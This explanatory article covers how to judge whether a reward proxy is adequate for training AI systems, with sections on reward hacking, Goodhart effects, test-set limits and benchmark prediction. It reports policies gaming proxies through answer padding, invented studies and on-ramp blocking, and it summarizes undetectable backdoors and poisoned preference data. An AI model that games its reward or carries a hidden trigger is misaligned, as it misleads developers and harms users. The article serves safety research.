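# What evidence would establish that a reward proxy is adequate for optimization

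## What does it mean for a reward proxy to be adequate?

A reward proxy is a score that stands in for what people want while an AI system trains. Nobody has a formula for "a helpful answer", and paying people to grade every answer in a training run costs too much, so developers use a cheaper substitute, such as a learned model of human preferences, an AI judge, or a set of software tests. A proxy is adequate if developers can train against it and still get what they wanted. Comparing the proxy with human judgment on a large set of existing answers isn't enough to establish this, because training changes which answers the system gives, and a proxy that agreed with people on the old answers may disagree with them on the new ones.

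### The parts of the system

The policy is the model being trained. It maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The base policy is the policy before any optimization against the proxy, usually a language model already trained on example answers written by people.

The most common learned proxy is a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A language model, with its usual output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, then learns to predict their picks. The usual assumption is that the chance of a pick depends only on the difference between the two scores r:

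P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%.

The gold standard is a more trusted judgment used to check the proxy, and its score is called the gold reward. It can come from careful human raters, an objective outcome, or a stronger model. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

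There are two main ways to optimize against a proxy. Best-of-n draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; the model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model, making high-scoring responses more likely, and usually subtracts a penalty for straying from the base policy:

maximize: average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

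KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response the new policy gives is e (about 2.7) times as likely as it was before, the divergence is 1 nat.

For best-of-n there is a formula. Line up the base policy's responses by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. That response wins when the other n − 1 draws all land beneath it, which makes it n·u^(n−1) times as common among winners as among single draws. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

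KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. The derivation assumes that ties are negligible, and the formula can badly overstate the movement when they aren't. In a toy example in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) while the formula grows without limit. This can happen when a policy has only two equally likely responses, because always choosing the same one only doubles its probability.

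KL divergence is a convenient measure of optimization strength, meaning how hard a method optimizes the proxy, as long as the method stays the same, but it is misleading for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

### A reward model that learned "longer is better"

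Among ordinary answers, longer ones are often better. A three-paragraph answer to a question about tax law, for example, usually contains more information than a one-line answer. A reward model that favors length will therefore agree with human raters fairly often, and a collection of ordinary answers may not reveal the problem. A policy trained against this reward model then learns to pad its answers because padding raises its score.

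In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a dataset of open-ended questions, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. They then sorted answers into narrow bands of length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained, compared with 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also trained a model without the reward model, using only a target length. On WebGPT, this model won 56% of comparisons against the base policy, and the model trained with the reward model won 58%.

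Those win rates came from language models simulating human annotators, and the paper acknowledges that these models may also favor longer responses. So the experiment is strong evidence about what the optimizer exploited, but weaker evidence about whether readers were worse off.

Length inflation still occurs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B against a reward model, and its average answer on a set of hard chat prompts doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Reward models can also favor short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models right and wrong answers to school math problems, some of normal length and some padded to nearly 500 words. An older model performed at chance on answers of normal length but favored the right answer when it was padded. Several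 newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

### Four ways for the agreement to break

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides this into four effects. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest proxy score also selects for measurement error that inflates the score, which is known as the winner's curse. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, such as answers longer than any in the reward model's training data. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising the proxy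 doesn't improve the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals games the measure because someone is using it.

The effects differ in how much damage they do. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

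Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 points brings a gold gain of only 1, but the gold reward still rises as long as the proxy does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy's error. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the strong version more likely.

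Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments and attributed it mainly to the extremal effect. They did not expect to see the adversarial effect because they judged their 2022 models too weak for it, and they warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable enough.

### Adequacy is a relation

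The "longer is better" reward model may be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. If it is used to choose the best of four answers from a policy that rarely writes more than 150 words, users will tend to get somewhat fuller answers, which may be just what they want. If the same reward model is used in a long reinforcement learning run, the answers may become far too long. A claim that a proxy is adequate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a starting policy, an optimizer, an optimization strength, a set of prompts and a standard of success.

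The starting policy matters because it determines which errors optimization can reach. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length explained less of the gain in the Stack Exchange experiment partly because the base policy's answers were already close to the length limit, which left little room for padding.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Multiplying every proxy score by ten doesn't change which responses best-of-n picks, but it does change the result of reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, because the penalty then weighs a tenth as much relative to the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. A test based only on rankings can't distinguish between two such models.

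An experiment in the same paper shows why a claim of adequacy should also specify the prompts. The team added a length penalty to a reward model and trained a small Llama model against the result. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice questions would have judged the penalized reward model adequate.

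Lamparth and colleagues also make this point formally. Their measure of how much a reward relies on a feature, such as length, depends on the reward, the list of features and the distribution of responses together. Training changes that distribution, so the reliance changes too.

### The strictest standard, and why almost no proxy meets it

One could try to get out of all this by demanding a proxy that is safe under any optimizer at any strength. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would take. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward put in opposite orders:

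J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected reward. A proxy is unhackable if there is no pair of policies where the second has a higher J under the proxy reward but a lower J under the true reward. Moving through a sequence of policies with rising proxy reward then can't lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more.

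That safety holds only while the robot makes fixed choices, though. If it can act at random, it might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten, which earns on average 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the owner. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 from each, so it scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. The idea of the proof is short. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, and blend them by flipping a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. As the weight moves, the blend's expected reward slides smoothly from worst to best. So for any other policy there is a weight at which the blend ties with it on the true reward, and a weight at which it ties on the proxy. If those weights differ, a blend halfway between them beats the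 policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. The only escape is for the weights to match for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically. (A proxy that gives every policy the same score also passes, uselessly.)

The full theorem covers any set of policies with some "volume", meaning room for small adjustments to the probabilities in every direction. Considering only policies that score near the top on the proxy doesn't avoid the theorem, because that set has volume too. For finite sets of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But a language model shifts probability among responses in small steps, so the finite result offers little reassurance.

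The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere, but not whether training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless reversals. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could solve climate change instead, which would score low on the proxy and high on the true reward. They suggest looser definitions that would ignore small reversals or weigh each one by its likelihood during training. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that a policy trained on one needs validation before deployment.

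### Standards a real proxy could meet

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under behavior they are used to. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes scores that never made sense, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy is a natural bar because a developer whose training run falls below it would have done better to skip the run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse's.

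One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The two correlate well under ordinary human driving. The self-driving cars, trained on speed alone, learned to block the on-ramps, so that the highway ran fast and the cars on the ramps never moved.

"No worse than before" is a low bar, however. A developer who spends a large budget on training wants improvement, and a natural measure is the share of the achievable gain:

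share = (gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward of the base policy) / (gold reward after training on the gold standard − gold reward of the base policy)

Both runs should use the same starting policy, optimizer and strength. Suppose the base policy scores 50 on the gold standard, and training directly on the gold standard would raise that to 70. A proxy that raises the score to 62 gains 12 of the 20 possible points, a share of 60%. A proxy that raises it to 51 has a share of 5% but still passes Laidlaw's test, while one that lowers it to 46 has a share of −20% and fails.

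Laidlaw and colleagues report results from which the share can be calculated for four simulated tasks. The KL penalty in the table is the usual one from language model training, at its best setting, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty | Trained on true reward | Share with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −0.93 | 70% |
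| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −2.65 | 1% |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −43.4 | −3% |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 8.54 | 18% |

Without a penalty, all four proxies fail to meet even the low standard. With the penalty, the traffic proxy does well. The pandemic proxy technically meets Laidlaw's standard, but its improvement is no bigger than the variation between runs and is only a small fraction of the possible gain.

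The share also has weaknesses. It requires a training run on the gold standard, which is unaffordable when the gold standard is a panel of human raters. The result of that run is the denominator, and it may fall short of the best possible. In the gridworld, the proxy-trained policy scored 9.17 with a different penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues derived from a theorem. This was higher than the score of the policy trained on the true reward, giving a share of 124%. They give no reference run for their language model task because the large reward model that served as the true reward could itself be hacked with enough optimization.

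*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mainly uses a related measure that doesn't need the reference run. This measure, the "normalised drop height", is how far true reward has fallen from its peak by the end of training. It detects overoptimization well, but it can't replace the share, because a proxy that raises the policy's true reward from 50 to 51 and holds it there has a drop of zero.

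All of these standards, including Skalse's, use averages, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a medical assistant's average rises from 50 to 62 on a gold scale of 0 to 100, but one answer in 10,000 now recommends a lethal dose. Even if each of those answers scores 0, they lower the average by at most a hundredth of a point. (The traffic average did collapse, but only because commute times have no upper limit, so a few trapped cars could lower it indefinitely.) Where a single failure can kill someone, the standard has to include a floor on the gold score and a maximum rate at which responses to the planned prompts may fall below it. For a tool that summarizes meeting notes, the standard might reasonably omit the floor and require only a decent share of the gain.

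## Why can a fixed test set not certify a proxy against a strong optimizer?

A developer who wants to show that a proxy is adequate usually starts with a test set. They collect prompts like the ones users send, sample answers from the base policy, and count how often the proxy's judgments disagree with the gold standard's. This gives a fair estimate of the proxy's error rate on the base policy's answers. But training moves the policy toward answers the proxy scores highly, including ones it overrates, so a kind of overrated answer that was too rare to appear in the test can become the policy's usual output.

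For this reason, Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee a good result on its own. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much the remaining uncertainty depends on the test set's size and the optimization strength.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the proxy makes no errors at all on m test items. (This is generous, since real reward models get plenty of comparisons wrong.) Suppose also that there is some region of exploits, which the base policy produces with probability p. One test item misses the region with probability 1 − p, so all m items miss it with probability

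(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

At p = 3/m this is e^−3, or about 5%. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any exploit region with probability above about 3/m, but not rarer ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

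With m = 3,000, the proxy might still give its highest scores to answers that cite a nonexistent medical study, as long as the base policy produces such answers no more than about once in 1,000. Best-of-n would then return one of these answers whenever at least one of the n draws contains an invented study. If the base policy invents a study with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

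| n | KL divergence by the usual formula (nats) | Answers with an invented study, if p = 0.001 | Clean test items needed to keep that share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 1,200 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 4,800 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | nearly 100% | 18 million |

The test and the optimizer both find exploits by sampling from the base policy, so if a test of m items has a 95% chance of catching a region, best-of-m has a 95% chance of exploiting it. A developer who wants exploits to stay rare therefore has to test many more responses than the optimizer will search through for one prompt. Keeping exploits below 1% requires p to be below about 0.01/n, and showing that takes about 300n clean items, as in the last column. For best-of-4 that is about 1,200 items, which is feasible, so a fixed test set can certify a proxy against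 a weak optimizer. This becomes harder as n grows, because the required test set grows in proportion.

### The same argument in nats

Reinforcement learning has no n, so we have to measure optimization strength by KL divergence instead. Dropping every response outside a region of initial probability p and scaling up those inside it equally moves the policy entirely into that region with the least KL divergence. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p), or about 6.9 nats for p = 0.001.

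With a budget of K nats, then, a region can take over completely if its probability is at least e^−K. A clean test rules out all such regions only if 3/m is no larger than e^−K, or

m ≥ 3e^K

At K = 10 this is about 66,000 clean items, and at K = 20 about 1.5 billion. Gao and colleagues, whose best-of-n runs went up to 10 nats, set aside 10,000 comparisons for testing their reward models. Even a perfect score on 10,000 independent items would cover only log(10,000/3), or about 8.1 nats.

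Meeting the rule's minimum doesn't make the proxy safe. After 66,000 clean items, an exploitable region with a probability of 1 in 22,000 could still exist. Best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, would return an exploit from that region 93% of the time. The rule allows this because it excludes only a complete takeover.

Partial takeovers can be very cheap. Raising a region's share from p to q, while leaving everything else in proportion, costs

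KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, this is about 0.37 nats. A policy that invents a study in one answer out of ten is therefore closer to the base policy, by this measure, than the best-of-4 policy is. Ruling out every region that could reach a 10% share within one nat takes about 1.7 million clean items, while the 3e^K rule gives eight. Gao and colleagues warned in general terms that a very small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

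Importance sampling, a method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, has a rule similar to the 3e^K rule. The method weights each sample by how many times likelier it is under the target distribution than under the one it was drawn from. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about e^KL samples are enough for an accurate estimate, and that far fewer are not, provided the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average.

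The proviso fails in the example with the 10% share. An invented study has a weight of 100 there and any other answer a weight of about 0.9, so by the KL of 0.37 nats, one or two samples would be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a particular event. It uses the divergence of the target distribution restricted to that event, which here is log(1/0.001), and gives about 1,000 samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which restates the result for rare events, attributes the difference to the fact that KL averages logarithms, which reduces the influence of rare, large weights. All of this also assumes that the tester knows the weights, but a developer who tests a proxy before training doesn't yet know which responses will become more likely.

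### Average error has the same problem

Some tests measure how far the proxy's scores are from the gold reward instead of counting mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case, measuring a reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² on the base policy's responses. It describes how far a new policy has moved from the base policy by a coverage coefficient C, which is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's responses.

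Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy gives 1 to answers with an invented study, which are worth 0, and is exactly right about everything else. The mean squared error on the base policy is then 0.001, which looks excellent. A policy that always invents a study has C = 1,000. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error under the new policy can be as large as

√(C × ε²)

and here that is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, the entire scale. The proxy is wrong by the maximum amount on every answer the new policy gives.

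Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method that relies on the reward model and the base policy will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy with coverage C or less by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). They also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. In one of their experiments, on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

Their remedy is an algorithm that penalizes large probability ratios, and they prove that, unlike best-of-n, it doesn't deteriorate as n grows. Limiting the ratios also makes a fixed test more useful, because if no response can become more than c times as likely as before, a set of responses with a probability of 0.1% can reach at most 0.1c%. Best-of-n has such a limit, with c = n. A KL penalty doesn't impose one, since the average log ratio can stay small while a few responses become thousands of times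 more likely.

### What the numbers assume

The calculations depend on several assumptions, most of which can make the test look stronger than it is. The items must be independent. If 3,000 items consist of 300 prompts with ten near-identical answers each, they provide little more evidence than 300 items would. The answers must also come from the base policy. A benchmark of other models' answers supports a bound on the exploit rate for those models, but the base policy's rate may be quite different. Finally, the gold standard must detect every error in the answers. If it detects only half of the invented studies, a test with no detected errors rules out only rates above 6/m.

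One assumption works the other way. The 63% figure treats exploits as equally likely on every prompt, which is the worst case, because a policy can't choose its prompts. Suppose the base policy invents studies only when people ask medical questions, which make up 1% of prompts, and does so in a tenth of those answers. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but best-of-1,000 can't push it above 1%. (For the people asking the medical questions, of course, nearly every answer would contain an invented study.)

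A proxy with a clean record on 3,000 items may have no exploits, and a developer who had good reasons to trust it beforehand still has them. But sampling alone can add only limited evidence to those reasons. If the proxy had an exploit region with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a clean record would be only 5% as likely as with a perfect proxy, so the test is decent evidence against such a region. If the region had a probability of 1 in 100,000, a clean record would be 97% as likely as with a perfect proxy, so the test is practically no evidence against it, yet best-of-60,000 would return an exploit from it 45% of the time.

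### Using the test set more than once

So far the developer has tested one proxy once. In practice, developers train many reward models, compare them on the same test set and keep the best, so the test score itself becomes a proxy that they optimize against. Suppose each of 60 reward models has a different exploit region, and a test item has a 0.001 probability of falling in it. Each model then has about a 5% chance that none of 3,000 test items falls in its region. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model shows no failures is about 95%, and the developers will keep such a model even though it still has an exploit region.

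If the developers had chosen the 60 candidates in advance, they would need only about 7,100 clean items, instead of 3,000, to restore the 95% confidence for all 60 together. Correction is harder when developers look at the results, change something and test again, because each new proxy then depends on the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem by simulating an analyst with 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set.

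Dwork and colleagues also give a bound based on counting. If developers have learned k pass-or-fail answers from a test set, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. For the exploit region with p = 0.001, offsetting this factor requires about 700 extra clean items for each answer. After 20 answers, the developers would need roughly 17,000 clean items to have the confidence that 3,000 gave them at the start.

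Their practical remedy, Thresholdout, keeps the test set hidden from the analyst. When the analyst asks about a result, the algorithm compares the training and test figures. If they roughly agree, it confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they don't, it returns a figure with random noise added and counts that answer against a limit. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. But developers could no longer read the test items their proxy got wrong, which is often how they learn to fix it.

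Thresholdout also doesn't solve the coverage problem. Like using a new test set for every proxy, it keeps the test score accurate for the distribution that the test set came from. But if that distribution is the base policy's, even a new test set will contain almost none of the answers that a heavily optimized policy gives.

### Proxies generalize beyond their test items

One objection is that the rule of three treats a proxy's answers as unrelated, so that any of them could be wrong. But a reward model is a learned function and a set of software tests is a program, so if either is right 3,000 times in a row, it has probably captured something general. This is a good objection, and for some proxies it is decisive. A program that checks whether a list is in order needs no billion-item test, because a programmer can read it and see that it works on every list.

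Nobody can yet inspect a learned reward model and determine what it has captured. The reward model that learned "longer is better" could do well on thousands of ordinary answers and still fail on the padded ones that training produces. So the objection must also assume that the proxy generalizes correctly in the direction the optimizer will push. Accurate scoring of the base policy's answers is weak evidence for that, and how well benchmark scores predict the results of training in practice is an empirical question.

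### Many errors stay out of reach

Another objection is that an optimizer may never find the exploits that a test missed. Best-of-16 will hardly ever draw a one-in-a-million response. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. If a run samples 100,000 responses and the policy stays close to where it started, there is only about a 10% chance that a one-in-a-million exploit appears at all. The 3e^K rule doesn't account for this, because it counts every region that fits within the KL budget, whether or not any training run would reach it.

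Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from where it started. Gao and colleagues point out that best-of-n searches near the base policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the step before. A 2,000-word answer to a simple question might have a probability of one in a billion under the base policy, so no run would sample it at the outset. But if slightly longer answers always get slightly more reward, the policy can still get there, since each step makes the next one easier to sample. A test on the base policy's answers can therefore certify the proxy only if we also assume that no path of rising proxy scores leads from the base policy to the exploit. Some theorems show that errors do no damage if the optimizer and the tails of the error meet certain conditions, but the test can't show that those conditions hold.

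### Tests can aim at high scores

A tester can also use proxy scores, instead of random sampling, to choose which responses to judge. To check a proxy for use with best-of-1,000, they could take 300 prompts, draw 1,000 responses to each, and use the gold standard to judge only the response with the highest proxy score. If all 300 are fine, the exploit rate under best-of-1,000 is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 300,000 clean items for the same conclusion, so this method draws the same number of responses but requires 1,000 times fewer gold judgments.

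This improvement works because the tester no longer uses a fixed test set. The test items now depend on the proxy, the optimizer and the optimization strength, so the tester needs new items whenever any of these changes. The method is this simple only because best-of-n needs no training. For reinforcement learning, the tester has to assume that the high-scoring responses they found resemble the ones that training will produce.

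Kaur's analysis also covers deliberate searches. Suppose a search finds a failure 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single unsuccessful search is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a passive test that is trying to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the search succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, an unsuccessful search is no evidence of safety. The value of a targeted test therefore depends on how often it would find an exploit if there were one, and that rate has to be measured, for instance on proxies with known exploits.

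Extrapolation can also reach past the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful behavior. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, and forecasts based on them could hold for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A factor of 1,000 is about 6.9 nats, so this could help a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists newer methods for rare failures, including some that use a model's internal activations to guide the estimate. Extrapolation assumes, however, that the unseen part of the tail continues the pattern of the visible part. In the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, rare behaviors also emerge because the number of queries grows. An optimizer changes the policy itself, so a forecast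 for that case would need its own check.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Cryptography provides an extreme case of a flaw that testing can miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could make the classifier approve any application that contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature could be hidden in the last few digits of the requested loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one. For certain simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a flaw that even someone with the weights and the training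 data can't efficiently detect.

The results concern classifiers, so they apply most directly to a proxy that only passes or fails an answer. They show that no efficient test, fixed or adaptive, can certify in general that such a judge is free of exploits. But ordinary training is also an efficient search that can only query the judge, so if the bank's testers can't find a signed input, a policy trained without the key can't be expected to find one either. The danger comes from someone who has the key and can put signed text into prompts or training data.

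The construction also requires control over the model's weights or over the randomness used in training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels of training examples can't achieve the same secrecy, and extends the argument to poisoned preference data for reward models. If training learns the hidden trigger from labeled examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko tested one kind of trigger that was easy to learn and one that was cryptographically hard on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with the easy trigger and both stayed at chance with the hard one. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a random sample of ordinary inputs may contain none.

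## How well do benchmark scores predict the policy that training produces?

A fixed test set can't rule out rare exploits, but scores on it might still predict which of several reward models will train the best policy. Developers often compare reward models by their ranking accuracy on a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and responses. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Several research groups have tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies by training policies against many reward models. Accuracy turns out to be a fairly good guide for best-of-n but a poor one for reinforcement learning, especially among reward models that all score well.

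### Ten reward models that took turns as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and the share of the achievable gain that a policy captured when they optimized it against the proxy.

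The Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and the performance of the resulting policies was 0.75 for best-of-n, with n = 1,280. (This correlation compares rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.) It was 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. A later comparison of several penalties gave 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. The paper doesn't explain why the two results without a penalty differ, so the PPO figure is rather uncertain.

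Even the best-of-n correlation leaves plenty of room for bad choices, since proxies with similar accuracy captured quite different shares of the gain. This wouldn't happen if a proxy's errors were just independent noise. In the bell-curve noise model that Gao and colleagues used, and with randomly drawn test pairs, accuracy determines how much of any proxy gain is real:

real share of the proxy gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

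At 65% accuracy, about a fifth of the gain is real; at 75%, half is; and at 90%, about nine tenths is. Wen and colleagues calculated this curve numerically and compared it with their best-of-n results, and some pairs of proxy and gold reward models were far from it. Although the accuracies were similar, the gold reward hardly fell as n grew with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another. The errors must therefore have had some structure that accuracy doesn't measure.

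The choice of test responses also mattered. Wen and colleagues sorted responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when it compared good responses with middling ones. Their explanation is that PPO optimizes harder and moves the policy into the range of good responses, so the proxy's ability to tell those apart matters more. Taking the test responses from the model to be optimized didn't consistently help. For best-of-n, the correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.64 using that model's responses and 0.75 using RewardBench's original mixture.

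The experiment was also a favorable case for benchmarks, because the ten reward models shared a starting model and a dataset and differed only in how many labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers differ in many other ways, and these differences may affect training without affecting accuracy.

### A strong link with best-of-n and a weak one with PPO

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The newer benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

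Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses (best-of-16) on seven sets of tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score and the average task result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, which is a strong linear relationship, but best-of-16 is weak optimization. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice among 16 made little difference.

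They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The table gives seven of the 17. (The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so they are comparable only within a column.)

| Reward model's starting model and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
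|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL, Skywork and Tulu data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, deliberately poor | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, deliberately poor | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

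Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score performed best in best-of-16 sampling but was nearly useless for PPO, where it raised the policy's average by less than half a point. Across all 17, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was about zero.

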